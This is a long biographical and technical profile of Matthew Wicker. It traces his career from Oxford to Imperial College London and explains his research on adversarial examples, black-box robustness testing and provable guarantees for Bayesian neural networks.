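# Matthew Wicker: career and research, from Oxford to Imperial College London

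## Career, collaborators and the ideas behind the work

Matthew Wicker is a computer scientist at Imperial College London who studies how to prove that machine learning systems behave safely. Most of his papers concern neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that a training procedure fits to example data. People can't check these programs line by line because they aren't written that way. Given a network and a precise statement of what it should do, Wicker tries to prove that the statement holds for every input in some range. In his later work, he tries to prove that it holds for every model that training could have produced if someone had tampered with the data.

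### Georgia and Oxford

In the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Wicker credits Marta Kwiatkowska with his first exposure to research as an undergraduate. Kwiatkowska was a professor of computing systems at the University of Oxford, where she headed the automated verification theme. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by Wicker, Xiaowei Huang and Kwiatkowska, describes a way to search for images that a classifier gets wrong. The paper lists Wicker as still at the University of Georgia and Huang at the University of Liverpool. Huang held a research post in Kwiatkowska's group from 2015 to 2017.

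Wicker was a doctoral student at Wolfson College, Oxford, from 2018 to 2022, according to the university's web page on Marta Kwiatkowska, who supervised him. He dated his thesis Michaelmas (autumn) term 2021. In 2021–22 he also worked as a research associate on FUN2MODEL, a project on probabilistic reasoning for deep learning that Kwiatkowska led with funding from the European Research Council.

Doctoral students in that group had been writing about the verification of probabilistic systems since the 1990s. Their subjects included wireless protocols, medical devices and DNA nanotechnology, and Min Wu, who started in 2015, wrote on provable guarantees for deep neural networks. Wicker's subject, neural networks whose weights follow a probability distribution, combines the group's interests in probabilistic systems and neural networks.

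Wicker names Luca Laurenti and Andrea Patane as his closest collaborators of the period. Laurenti did his doctorate in the group from 2014 to 2018 and returned as a research officer from 2019 to 2021. Patane, a doctoral student from 2017 to 2021, wrote his thesis on the adversarial robustness of Gaussian processes, another family of probabilistic models. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning publications, lists six papers by Wicker from 2019 to 2022. Laurenti and Patane co-wrote all six, and Kwiatkowska co-wrote five. By June 2023 Laurenti had moved to TU Delft and Patane to Trinity College Dublin.

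Wicker wrote many of his papers with others, and in his thesis he specifies what he contributed. For the group's 2019 paper on statistical guarantees, he designed and implemented all the experiments, which included coding several methods of Bayesian inference to compare them. He did more of the theoretical work for a 2020 extension to autonomous navigation. For the 2020 paper on provable safety for Bayesian networks, he came up with the main idea, implemented it and wrote the paper, while other authors proved the theorems. For its 2021 sequel, on networks that make a series of decisions in a control loop, he supplied the motivation, the method, the code and the first proof sketches, and his co-authors worked out the proofs in detail.

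### The Alan Turing Institute and Imperial College London

*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023), a June 2023 preprint that extended the 2020 paper, still listed Wicker at Oxford. By November he had a post at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratla and Weller, 2023), a study of algorithmic fairness, gives this affiliation. Vihari Piratla was then at Cambridge, and Adrian Weller was at both Cambridge and the Turing.

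Weller also co-wrote two 2023 papers with Wicker and Juyeon Heo on the explanations people extract from neural networks; Piratla joined them on one and Luca Costabello on the other. Wicker had started working on fairness in a 2022 paper with Elias Benussi and the Oxford group. He also continued his Bayesian work. Adhi Saravanan, who studied engineering at Cambridge from 2020 to 2024, names Wicker and Weller as the advisers of his master's research on certifying properties of Bayesian neural networks.

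In February 2025 Wicker gave a seminar for a British doctoral training centre in safe and trusted AI. The announcement, STAI CDT's *Proving the Robustness of Learning Algorithms* (2025), describes him as a lecturer at Imperial, a research associate at the Turing and a former Google DeepMind scholar at Oxford. A November 2025 paper lists Imperial as his only affiliation. As of October 2026, Imperial College London's *Academic staff* page listed him as Assistant Professor in Computing. British universities commonly use "lecturer" and "assistant professor" for the same grade, so the new title need not mean a promotion.

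At Imperial his most frequent co-authors have been Philip Sosnin and Calvin Tsay, an associate professor who works on optimisation and control. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, November 2025) concerns the effect of changes to training data, and its third author is Josh Collyer of the Turing. The methods draw on Tsay's field and include mixed-integer programming, a standard optimisation tool.

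ML Anthology lists four more 2025 papers on a second page for Wicker, under *Wicker, Matthew Robert*. He wrote one, on privacy, with Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, a professor at Imperial, and with Weller, Igor Shilov, Adrianna Janik and Mark Niklas Müller. He wrote another, on tampered training data, with Müller, Maximilian Baader, Sosnin and Tsay. The other two were with earlier collaborators, one with Patane on networks that run at reduced numerical precision and one with Piratla on steering a model's attention.

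### Adversarial examples and local robustness

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture, assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list, and chooses the most probable class. Suppose a classifier sorts road signs into speed limits and warnings and receives a photograph of a 50 km/h sign, a case Wicker and colleagues used in their 2023 preprint. Each of their images consists of 2,352 numbers, enough for 28 by 28 pixels in three colours. If each number changes by at most two steps on a brightness scale of 255, a person will still see the same sign. If a picture within those limits makes the classifier answer "warning", it is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that a network which classified the original correctly misclassifies the altered version.

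The definition depends on what "slightly" means, so a researcher has to choose a measure of distance and a maximum. One common measure is the largest change to any single number, as in the road-sign case. Another is how many numbers changed, regardless of the size of each change. Wicker and colleagues noted in the 2017 testing paper that the measure would ideally match human perception, but in practice researchers use mathematical distances because they are easy to compute. The same paper shows a traffic light that a well-known object recognition network misreads after a few pixels change. Wicker and colleagues called such cases somewhat artificial, since a real car would consult other sensors before acting, but still thought them reason enough to strengthen networks before anyone relies on them.

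Local robustness is the property that rules such pictures out. Write *f* for the network, *T* for a region of inputs and *S* for the set of acceptable outputs. The network is locally robust on *T* if

*f(x)* is in *S* for every *x* in *T*.

For the road sign, *T* is the set of all images within two brightness steps of the photograph, and *S* contains every output that ranks "speed limit" above "warning". The same form fits a network that outputs a quantity, such as a steering angle, where *S* would be the angles within some tolerance of the right one. The property is "local" because it concerns one photograph and its near neighbours, so a network can have it for one picture of a sign but not for another.

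### Testing, certification and verification

One way to examine the road-sign classifier is testing, which means trying altered pictures to see whether the answer changes. A single picture that changes it proves that the network is not locally robust there, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that the network is robust, because the region is far too large to search completely. A clever search only improves the odds of finding such a picture. Even if each number can change only in whole brightness steps, it has five possible values (two down, one down, unchanged, one up, two up), and 2,352 such numbers make roughly 10^1,644 pictures.

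A proof has to cover the whole region at once. Sosnin and colleagues classify proof methods by whether they are sound and whether they are complete. A sound method declares a statement true only when it is true, and a complete method confirms every true statement. They reserve "verification" for methods that are both, and use "certification" for methods that are sound but incomplete. Many people also use "verification" loosely for the whole field, including Wicker in the abstract of his 2025 seminar.

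Certification can miss true statements because it approximates to save computation. A common technique, interval bound propagation, pushes lower and upper limits through the network's arithmetic step by step to enclose every result the network could give. For example, one brightness value in a picture of a road sign might lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and two units in a very small network might each copy it. The network subtracts the second copy from the first, adds 0.1, and outputs "speed limit" if the total is positive. The copies are always equal, so the total is always 0.1 and the output never changes. But interval bound propagation treats the copies as if they could differ, so it only places the total between −0.1 and 0.3 and can't certify the output.

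Interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent. Each lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the method bounds their difference between −0.2 and 0.2, and the total between −0.1 and 0.3. Because that last range includes negative numbers, the method cannot certify the network, even though the network is robust. The range always contains the real total, so if the whole range were positive, the real total would be too.

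An exact method would keep track of the link and give the right answer, but the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. In their fairness paper, Wicker and colleagues say that computing interval bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, whereas the exact approach they compare it with can take a number of steps that grows exponentially. This is why most of Wicker's methods certify networks but do not verify them in the strict sense. When a method fails to produce a certificate, the network may be unsafe or the bounds may be too loose.

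### Bayesian neural networks

An ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over them. The engineer starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses what weights are plausible before any data arrive, and Bayes' rule then updates it:

*p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)*.

Here *w* stands for the weights and *D* for the training data. The likelihood, *p(D | w)*, measures how well a given set of weights accounts for the data, and the left-hand side is the posterior. To classify the road sign, the BNN in effect averages the class probabilities from every network in the posterior, counting the more probable networks more heavily, and picks the class with the highest average.

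The exact posterior cannot be computed for networks of any useful size, so engineers approximate it. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution, usually a Gaussian, as closely as possible, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws a large sample of weights. A proof about a BNN is therefore a proof about the approximation, which is the right target for safety purposes because the approximation is what will run.

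The extra machinery in a BNN is attractive because it provides a measure of uncertainty. Wicker's thesis starts from two weaknesses of ordinary networks: adversarial examples fool them, and they are typically very confident in the wrong answers they give. If the networks in a BNN's posterior disagree about an unusual image, their average prediction is less confident, and a system can refer the decision to someone else. Earlier experiments had shown that this uncertainty often flags adversarial examples, but it is not a reliable defence by itself because attackers have since designed images that fool the uncertainty estimate as well.

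Local robustness has to be redefined for a model of this kind, and Wicker's work uses two definitions. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is locally robust on the region *T*. Decision robustness means that the averaged decision stays acceptable across *T*.

Probabilistic robustness and the robustness of the decision can differ. Suppose the posterior held just ten equally likely networks. Eight give "speed limit" a probability of at least 0.9 on every nearby picture, while an attacker can push the other two to zero. Probabilistic robustness is 0.8, and the average never falls below 0.72, so the decision is still robust. Now suppose six networks give only 0.55 on every nearby picture, and an attacker can push the other four to zero with the same picture. Probabilistic robustness is 0.6, but the average drops to 0.33 and the decision flips.

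For the real 50 km/h sign, Wicker and colleagues proved that the averaged probability of "speed limit" is at least 0.81 for every image in the region, which rules out adversarial examples there. They also gave the network a nonsense sign and proved that neither class can reach a probability of 0.75, their threshold for a confident answer, for that picture or any of its neighbours. This guarantees that the network is unsure about the nonsense sign, as it should be, though such a guarantee would make little sense for a system meant always to pick a class.

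### What the guarantees are for

Wicker explains the reasons for his work most fully in the introduction to his thesis. Programmers once wrote programs by hand and could then try to prove them correct. Machine learning took over tasks that were too complex or too poorly defined to program by hand, such as medical diagnosis and driving, and those same features make proofs difficult. Because mistakes in these tasks do the most harm, Wicker holds that learned systems must come with safety guarantees before anyone deploys them or asks the public to trust them. He warns that a slight change of hue on a pathology slide could produce a diagnosis of cancer, and that a change of lighting could swing a car's steering.

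He also writes with regulators in mind, since they may want concrete proof that a model is correct. The thesis offers two strengths of evidence. The weaker is statistical, such as 99% confidence that a robustness estimate has an error of at most 1%. The stronger is a guarantee, with no confidence level attached, that the network's decision is robust on the given region, but it is much harder to compute. Two years later, the fairness paper makes a similar case to users and other stakeholders as well as regulators.

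By the 2025 seminar, the argument was shorter and broader in scope. According to the STAI CDT abstract, machine learning is hard to use where safety is critical because it is opaque and can fail in many ways, and formal guarantees are the remedy. The talk moved from ruling out adversarial examples to proving that a learning algorithm can withstand attacks on its dataset. There appears to be no public interview or position paper by Wicker on wider AI risk or on what AI regulation should require.

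Wicker's thesis is not entirely consistent about how much its guarantees establish. The abstract presents the first provable guarantees for BNNs as "enabling their deployment in safety-critical scenarios", while the introduction makes the more modest and better-supported claim that proof against adversarial examples is a prerequisite for deployment. A certificate for the 50 km/h sign covers small changes of brightness to one photograph, but not a sign behind a branch or the next sign along the road. Wicker's later papers are more careful. The fairness study warns that proving one prediction fair to one person does not show that a model will treat new people fairly, and Sosnin and colleagues present proof as a complement to ordinary performance testing.

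## Testing image classifiers by searching for failures

Wicker's research career began with SafeCV, a program that looks for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier get it wrong. Wicker and colleagues released the program and presented the paper describing it in April 2018 at TACAS, a conference on tools for analysing software and other systems. SafeCV is a black-box method, meaning that it can submit images and read the resulting class probabilities but has no access to the network's weights. Most attacks at the time were white-box: they used the weights to calculate a gradient, which shows how to alter each pixel to lower the probability the network assigns to the right answer. Wicker and colleagues wanted to do without this information, partly because a network's weights can change as it learns from new data.

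### Features, players and tree search

SafeCV chooses which pixels to change without using a gradient. It relies on SIFT, a computer vision algorithm that doesn't use neural networks. SIFT repeatedly blurs and shrinks an image and marks spots, called keypoints, that stay lighter or darker than their surroundings. Each keypoint has a position, a size and a strength. SafeCV centres a bell-shaped probability distribution on each keypoint and gives stronger keypoints more weight, so it is most likely to choose pixels near them. This approach assumes that a classifier depends on much the same structures as human vision, which SIFT roughly approximates. According to an appendix, the two won't match exactly, so SafeCV adjusts the keypoint weights during the search based on the network's responses.

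SafeCV alters an image in a series of moves, which Wicker and colleagues describe as a game between two players within the program. Player I chooses a keypoint. Player II then chooses pixels around it and whether to brighten or darken them. They take turns until the classifier's answer changes or the image differs from the original by more than the user allows. The payoff for an adversarial example is one divided by its distance from the original, so smaller changes score higher.

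The game splits a choice among thousands of pixels into a choice of keypoint and then a choice of pixel near it. Researchers can also change Player II's goal. If Player II cooperates with Player I, perfect play leads to the closest adversarial example to the original image that the moves can reach. If Player II works against Player I, the adversarial example is farther from the original, and if Player II picks pixels at random, the distance is somewhere in between. The experiments used the cooperative version.

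The possible moves form a tree with the original image at its root. Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, explores the tree by sampling. In each round it follows promising moves down to the edge of the part explored so far, adds the next possible moves, and plays at random from there until the game ends. It then passes the payoff back up the path. To choose between moves, it gives move *j* the score

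*r̄ⱼ + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)*,

where *r̄ⱼ* is the average payoff after that move, *nⱼ* is how often the search has tried it, and *n* is how often the search has visited the position it starts from. The first term favours moves that have worked well. The second grows when the search neglects a move, so an unlucky start doesn't rule it out for good. The user can stop the search at any time and keep the best adversarial example so far.

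### What SafeCV found

Wicker and colleagues tested SafeCV on 1,000 randomly chosen images from each of two standard datasets, MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They allowed one minute per image. On average, SafeCV changed 14.1 dimensions of an MNIST image and 9 of a CIFAR-10 image. Dimensions are the numbers that make up an image, one for each grey pixel and three for each colour pixel.

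For comparison, they quoted published results for two white-box attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which treats the search as an optimisation problem, needed 8.5 changes on MNIST and 5.8 on CIFAR-10. Two versions of the saliency-map attack, which ranks pixels by their influence on the output, needed 17 and 20 on MNIST and 25 and 20 on CIFAR-10. SafeCV therefore beat the saliency-map attack without access to the weights. The CIFAR-10 figures are not strictly comparable because, according to a footnote, the Carlini-Wagner figure counts pixels while the others count dimensions. Its 5.8 pixels could be 5.8 to 17.4 dimensions, a range that includes SafeCV's 9. The Carlini-Wagner attack was clearly ahead only on MNIST, where the two units are the same.

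Wicker and colleagues tested the winning network from a challenge run by Nexar, a company that had published more than 18,000 dashboard-camera images. The network classified images as showing a red light, a green light or none, and was over 90% accurate. Each image had 37,632 dimensions, and changing 4.85 of them on average was enough to change the answer. SafeCV took about 0.3 seconds per image. The researchers then tried to change every answer to "green". About 500 of 1,000 images were not already classified as green, and SafeCV succeeded on all of them by changing an average of 3.23 dimensions, or roughly one pixel. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence.

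Larger photographs needed more changes. In two published examples, VGG16, a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes, classified a great white shark as a tiger shark after 113 changes and a pinwheel as a radio telescope after 287.

In 2017, other researchers argued that adversarial examples needn't worry makers of self-driving cars, because the effect disappears when the camera moves. In reply, Wicker and colleagues printed an altered picture of an Oxford traffic light and photographed it from several angles and distances. The object recognition network YOLO repeatedly misidentified the light as objects such as ovens and microwaves. Wicker and colleagues attributed this to SIFT, which finds the same keypoints at any scale or rotation. But SIFT only explains where SafeCV searches in an image, not how a network will respond to a photograph of the altered image. The photographs are better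 evidence that such failures can survive camera movement, though they don't show how often this happens.

### When a failed search would prove safety

The testing paper also has a theorem about what follows if the search finds nothing. Imagine a grid of images that differ from the original by whole multiples of a step *τ* in each dimension. Only finitely many of them lie within a given distance *d*, so a program could in principle check them all. To deal with the images in between, the theorem uses a Lipschitz constant *ħ*, which limits how fast the network's output can change. If the differences between two images add up to *x*, the network's confidence in a class can differ by less than *ħx*. Let *ℓ* be the smallest change in confidence that ever comes with a change of class. Then if

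*τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ*

and a complete search of the grid finds no adversarial example within *d*, none exists anywhere within *d*. An image that is at most *τ*/2 from a grid image differs from it in confidence by less than *ħτ*/2. That is no more than *ℓ*, so the class can't change.

The proof assumes that every image is within *τ*/2 of a grid image, which isn't true in many dimensions. At the centre of a grid cell, every dimension is off by *τ*/2, so for an MNIST image, with 784 dimensions, the differences add up to 392*τ*. Another problem is that the gap *ℓ* is practically zero, because a network's confidence varies continuously and two images on either side of a class boundary can have almost identical confidence.

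Even with a sound condition on the step, the search is too large to finish. Wicker and colleagues estimated the number of game states at 1,000^20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 50,000^100 for the larger photographs that VGG16 classifies. Checking the smaller number, 10^60, at a billion states a second would take 10^51 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

In practice, SafeCV stops at a time limit or when its best result hasn't improved for a set number of rounds, such as 10 or 20. In the experiments, it also set pixels to their minimum or maximum values, which skips most of the grid that the theorem requires. So the theorem doesn't apply when a one-minute search finds no fault.

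### Bounds on the nearest failure

A follow-up by Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, made an unfinished search more informative. They tried to measure the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example, which they called the maximum safe radius. They fixed both problems with the earlier theorem by making the condition on the grid step depend on the number of dimensions and by replacing *ℓ* with the network's margin at each grid image, which is its confidence in the top class minus its confidence in the runner-up. Wicker did this research as a visiting undergraduate at Oxford, and *Theoretical Computer Science* published the paper in 2020.

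The program, DeepGame, computes upper and lower bounds on the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. Any adversarial example gives an upper bound, and Monte Carlo tree search keeps looking for closer ones. The lower bound comes from A*, a search method that examines images in order of their estimated distance to a failure. The bound is valid only if the estimate is never too high, which the Lipschitz constants ensure. If the margin is 0.6 and the constants for the two classes add up to 3, for example, the image must move by at least 0.2 before the classifier's answer can change. Once A* has found no failure among the grid images up to some distance, that distance is a lower bound, apart from an error that depends on the grid step. If a user stops the search early, the two bounds still give a range for the true distance.

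But the range can be very wide. For one MNIST image of a "4", Wu and colleagues showed that no adversarial example existed within a distance of 0.012 and found one at 2.84, more than 200 times as far away. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared changes. A single round of A* could take hours once the tree was large, and the work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The guarantees also don't apply when distance means the number of changed pixels, so they could not have covered the traffic-light results.

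DeepGame can also make Player I an opponent, who picks the features that are hardest to exploit. This shows whether any feature of an image resists attack when only that feature is changed. Wu and colleagues divided a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship into ten features. At a distance of 0.48 from the original image, at least one feature was still robust, but beyond 1.75 an attacker could succeed in any of them.

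The follow-up also retested SafeCV against other attacks on newly trained networks, this time counting pixels for every attack. SafeCV did worse than in 2018, averaging 27.96 pixels on MNIST and 9.19 on CIFAR-10. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed 7.07 and 3.52, and a version of DeepGame that gives up the guarantee to find failures faster needed 6.11 and 2.86. SafeCV also lost most of its speed advantage. According to the 2018 paper, the saliency-map attack took several minutes per image and the Carlini-Wagner attack ten times as long. In the retest, they took about 3 and 17 seconds on MNIST, compared with 12 for SafeCV.

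### Objects in three dimensions

In *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting* (2019), Wicker and Kwiatkowska extended the search for failures to networks that recognise objects from 3D data, such as a self-driving car's laser scans. This data often covers only part of an object, so the attack removes data instead of altering it. The main targets were PointNet, which reads a list of points in space, and VoxNet, which divides space into small cubes.

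PointNet condenses its input into 1,024 numbers, each the maximum of some quantity over all the points. A point that supplies none of these maxima has no effect on the answer. In a typical object of 2,048 points, only about 450 to 500 were critical, meaning that removing one would change these numbers. PointNet's designers had taken this as a sign of robustness, since most randomly removed points don't matter. Wicker and Kwiatkowska saw that an attacker could target the critical points. Their algorithm ranks these points and removes them one by one, keeping each removal that doesn't raise the network's confidence in the right class. Once the network's answer changes, the algorithm puts back any points it didn't need to remove.

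The tests used 200 objects per network. On ModelNet40, a benchmark with 40 types of object, VoxNet's accuracy fell from 76.1% to zero when the algorithm removed at most 6.5% of the input. When a random quarter of the input was removed, its accuracy was still 60.9%. PointNet's accuracy on the same benchmark was 79.4% when it lost a random quarter of its points, but only 17.9% when the algorithm chose them. In one example, a network classified a man in a winter coat as a plant after 32 points were removed.

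PointNet was more robust on real laser scans from KITTI, a self-driving dataset, where it was still right 37.5% of the time after half the points were removed in a targeted attack. The attack can remove points from anywhere on an object, whereas a real obstacle hides whatever is behind it. The figures therefore describe a worst case, which is much worse than tests with random removal had suggested.

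The paper proves that the algorithm finds the smallest possible removal if it tries every order of the critical points. But 450 points have about 10^1,000 orders, and the experiments on the ModelNet benchmarks allowed two to five seconds per object, far too little time to try them all.

### Robustness testing since then

Researchers now usually test resistance to few-pixel changes with several attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes the standard set as two gradient-based attacks and one random search, with an image counted as broken if any of them succeeds. Tree search is now also used in proof methods. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses a Monte Carlo-style search to decide which part of a proof to attempt next.

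There are now also proofs for changes to a few pixels, which DeepGame's guarantees did not cover. In *FocusBranch*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) tested small image classifiers against changes to between three and six pixels, excluding images with known failures, and proved robustness in 2,799 of 3,189 cases. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels from an MNIST image, so their method bounds the effect of many choices together and splits a group only when the bound is too loose. Unlike SafeCV, it needs the network's weights. It is also still limited to small problems. On CIFAR-10, they tried only three-pixel changes and proved robustness in four out of five cases.

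## Guarantees for Bayesian neural networks

In his doctoral thesis, Wicker moved from searching for failures in ordinary neural networks to proving that there are none in Bayesian neural networks (BNNs). He shows how to compute both statistical guarantees and stricter ones, and how to train BNNs so that proofs about them succeed more often.

### Two definitions of robustness

Write *fʷ* for the network with weights *w*. As before, *T* is a region of inputs and *S* is the set of acceptable outputs. Probabilistic robustness is

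*P(T, S)* = the probability, when *w* follows the posterior *p(w | D)*, that *fʷ(x)* is in *S* for every *x* in *T*.

Decision robustness concerns the BNN's final answer, *ŷ(x)*, which is the answer with the lowest expected cost. If all wrong classes cost the same, this is the class with the highest average probability. For a numerical output with squared error as the cost, it is the average output. The decision is robust if

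*ŷ(x)* is in *S* for every *x* in *T*.

Probabilistic robustness can take any value from 0 to 1, but a decision is either robust or not. In Wicker's examples, each with five networks, probabilistic robustness is 0.66 for a classification and 0.45 for a numerical output, yet both decisions are robust. A low value therefore doesn't show that an adversarial example exists. Wicker suggests using probabilistic robustness to compare posteriors, or as a worst-case measure of a BNN's uncertainty.

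Most proof methods for neural networks can't establish either property because, as Wicker and colleagues explain, they assume that each weight has a fixed value. If an engineer drew a thousand networks from a Gaussian posterior and proved that each one was robust, the results would be good statistical evidence about the posterior. They wouldn't prove that any positive share of it is robust, because any finite set of networks has a total probability of zero under a Gaussian posterior.

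### Estimating robustness by sampling

*Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), which Wicker wrote with Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and other colleagues, developed the statistical approach. Their program draws a set of weights from the posterior, which gives an ordinary network, and checks whether that network is robust on *T*. It repeats this many times and reports the share of networks that pass.

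The user chooses the largest acceptable error, *θ*, and the largest acceptable probability, *γ*, of exceeding it. A standard result, the Chernoff bound, then gives a sufficient number of samples:

*n = ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)*.

For an error of 0.01 at 99% confidence, the number of checks required is ln(2/0.01) / (2 × 0.01²), or 26,492 after rounding up. At 95% confidence, it is 18,445. Halving the error quadruples the number. A larger network doesn't require more checks, but each one takes longer.

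Often far fewer samples are enough. If nearly all networks pass, or nearly all fail, the share that passes varies less from sample to sample than if half of them pass. The program therefore calculates a confidence interval for the robustness after each check, and uses a tighter formula, the Massart bound, once the interval excludes one half. In the thesis, this cuts the 18,445 samples to as few as 3,283. But the program must keep updating its running result, which makes it harder to check many networks in parallel.

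The formula covers only sampling error, so the estimate also depends on how the program checks each network. An attack can miss failures, which makes the estimate too high, while interval bound propagation can reject robust networks, which makes it too low. Wicker tried both on a BNN that predicts the drag of yacht designs, requiring that a 1% change in the inputs move the output by no more than 5%. The average robustness was 0.995 with an attack and 0.883 with interval bounds. A similar BNN for naval propulsion data was completely vulnerable.

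Cardelli and colleagues estimated only probabilistic robustness. Wicker, working alone, extended the method to decisions in his thesis. For each sampled network, his program finds the lowest probability given to the right class anywhere in *T*, then averages these values. The result is cautious because the worst picture can differ from network to network, whereas a real attacker has to fool the networks' average prediction with a single picture.

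Checking one road-sign image took up to six minutes. Wicker acknowledges that randomised smoothing, an alternative statistical method that averages a classifier's predictions over noisy copies of the input, works on much larger problems. But it changes the classifier and gives weaker guarantees when the classifier's confidence is low.

### Proofs from boxes of weights

A program that estimates from sampled networks can be wrong, however many it samples. To remove this risk, Wicker and his co-authors checked infinitely many networks at once in their 2020 paper. Their program samples a set of weights and gives each weight a range around its sampled value. The ranges form a box in which every point is a network.

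Interval bound propagation can then bound the outputs of all the networks in the box for all the inputs in *T* at once. For an ordinary network, the program multiplies a range of inputs by a fixed weight, but here the weight is also a range. The program therefore computes the four products of the two ranges' end points and keeps the smallest and largest. If the output range lies within *S*, every network in the box is robust, and the box's posterior probability counts towards probabilistic robustness.

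A simple example is the network *f(x) = wx*, where *w* follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The input *x* lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and outputs above 0.5 are safe. For the box of weights from 0.8 to 1.2, the output lies between 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32, so every network in the box is safe. The box extends two standard deviations either side of the mean and has a probability of 0.954, so probabilistic robustness is at least 0.954.

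A second box, from 0.6 to 0.8, has outputs between 0.54 and 0.88. It is also safe, and raises the lower bound to 0.977. The true value is above 0.9999, since any *w* above 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, is safe. Most of the shortfall comes from weights above 1.2, which are safe but outside both boxes.

A single large box doesn't always work. The box from 0.5 to 1.5 contains almost all the probability, but its lowest output is 0.45, so it fails the check and adds nothing. It fails because some of the weights in it are unsafe. In a larger network, a wide box can fail even if all its weights are safe, because the interval bounds are loose.

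To find an upper bound, the program looks for boxes in which every network fails. It uses an attack to choose an input and then checks that the whole box gives an unacceptable output for it. If the safe boxes are *H₁, H₂, …* and the unsafe ones are *K₁, K₂, …*, and no two boxes overlap, then

*P(H₁) + P(H₂) + … ≤ P(T, S) ≤ 1 − P(K₁) − P(K₂) − …*

The main difficulty is the number of weights. If the weights are independent, as engineers commonly assume, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities for each weight. With 5,000 weights, a box that extends two standard deviations either side of the mean has a probability of about 10^−101. It would have to extend four standard deviations to reach 73%, and five to reach 99.7%. Useful boxes must therefore be wide compared with the posterior, but wide boxes make the output bounds loose, so a posterior with little spread is easier to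 certify.

None of this applies when the posterior approximation is a finite list of networks, as with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). The boxes can then have zero width, and the program adds up the probabilities of the networks that pass.

### Collision avoidance and larger networks

Wicker tested the lower bound on a BNN that advises a pilot whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The network takes four numbers that describe the encounter, scores nine possible advisories and outputs the highest-scoring one. It had 512 hidden neurons, was trained on roughly five million examples and was 91% accurate.

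Two of the tests required the BNN to recommend the same advisory throughout a region. The lower bound on probabilistic robustness was 0.9739 for "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more" and 0.9701 for the corresponding climb advisory. These took 136 and 117 seconds, with 10,500 and 9,000 sampled boxes. The other two tests required that the BNN never recommend a descent, or a climb, where it would be dangerous. Both bounds were 0.9999, after 2,000 boxes and 26 seconds. The bounds apply to networks drawn from the posterior and cover only a few chosen regions, so they don't prove that the averaged advice is right, or that it is safe elsewhere.

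The original 2020 paper gave only lower bounds on probabilistic robustness. In their 2023 preprint, Wicker and colleagues added upper bounds and a method for decisions, which uses every box, whether safe or not. For each box, the program finds the lowest probability that any network in it assigns to the right class for any input in *T*. It weights this by the probability of the box, and assumes that networks outside the boxes give the right class a probability of zero. For example, if the boxes cover 95% of the posterior and the probability of the right class never falls below 0.9 in any of them, its average probability is at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The certificate of 0.81 for the 50 km/h sign is a bound of this kind.

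By then the method could certify a road-sign network with 471,000 parameters, if the network had been trained for robustness. The 2024 version handled images with more than 16,000 input values. Wicker and colleagues also used it to test whether BNNs are reliably unsure about unfamiliar inputs. In some cases they could prove this for random noise but not for more structured unfamiliar images, which are probably the more realistic problem.

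Other researchers have since obtained tighter bounds with less general methods. BNN-DP, published in 2023, uses dynamic programming to follow the possible outputs of each layer instead of putting boxes around the weights. This helps because two layers of 512 neurons have 262,144 weights between them but only 512 outputs. According to Wicker and colleagues, BNN-DP is more precise than their method but applies only to decision robustness. A 2024 method by Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio uses mixed-integer programming and applies only to probabilistic robustness.

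### Training with a worst-case adversary

Certificates are easier to obtain if training aims for them. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the likelihood rewards weights that give the right label a high probability for each training example. Wicker replaced this with the lowest probability that the right label receives anywhere near the example:

*p(y | x, w)* = the average, over perturbation sizes *ε*, of the minimum of *f_yʷ(x′)* for all *x′* within *ε* of *x*.

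Here *f_yʷ* is the probability that the network gives to label *y*. Weights that fit the data but allow adversarial examples near it now get a low likelihood, and so a low posterior probability. Because only the likelihood changes, the method works with any way of approximating the posterior, and Wicker tested it with five of them.

The exact minimum is too hard to compute, so the program either estimates it with an attack or bounds it with interval bound propagation. Training with the bound roughly doubled the largest perturbation that Wicker could certify, compared with either ordinary training or training against an attack.

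With this method, up to 75% of MNIST test images had certified correct answers when each pixel could change by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10 the figure was up to 50%, but each colour value could change by only 1/255, a single brightness step.

### Are Bayesian networks naturally robust?

In the thesis, Wicker also argues that BNNs are a good starting point because theory and experiments suggest they resist attack even without special training. The theory comes from a 2020 conference paper he co-wrote and its extended version, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022). The extended version argues that averaging over a posterior can remove the gradient that many attacks follow.

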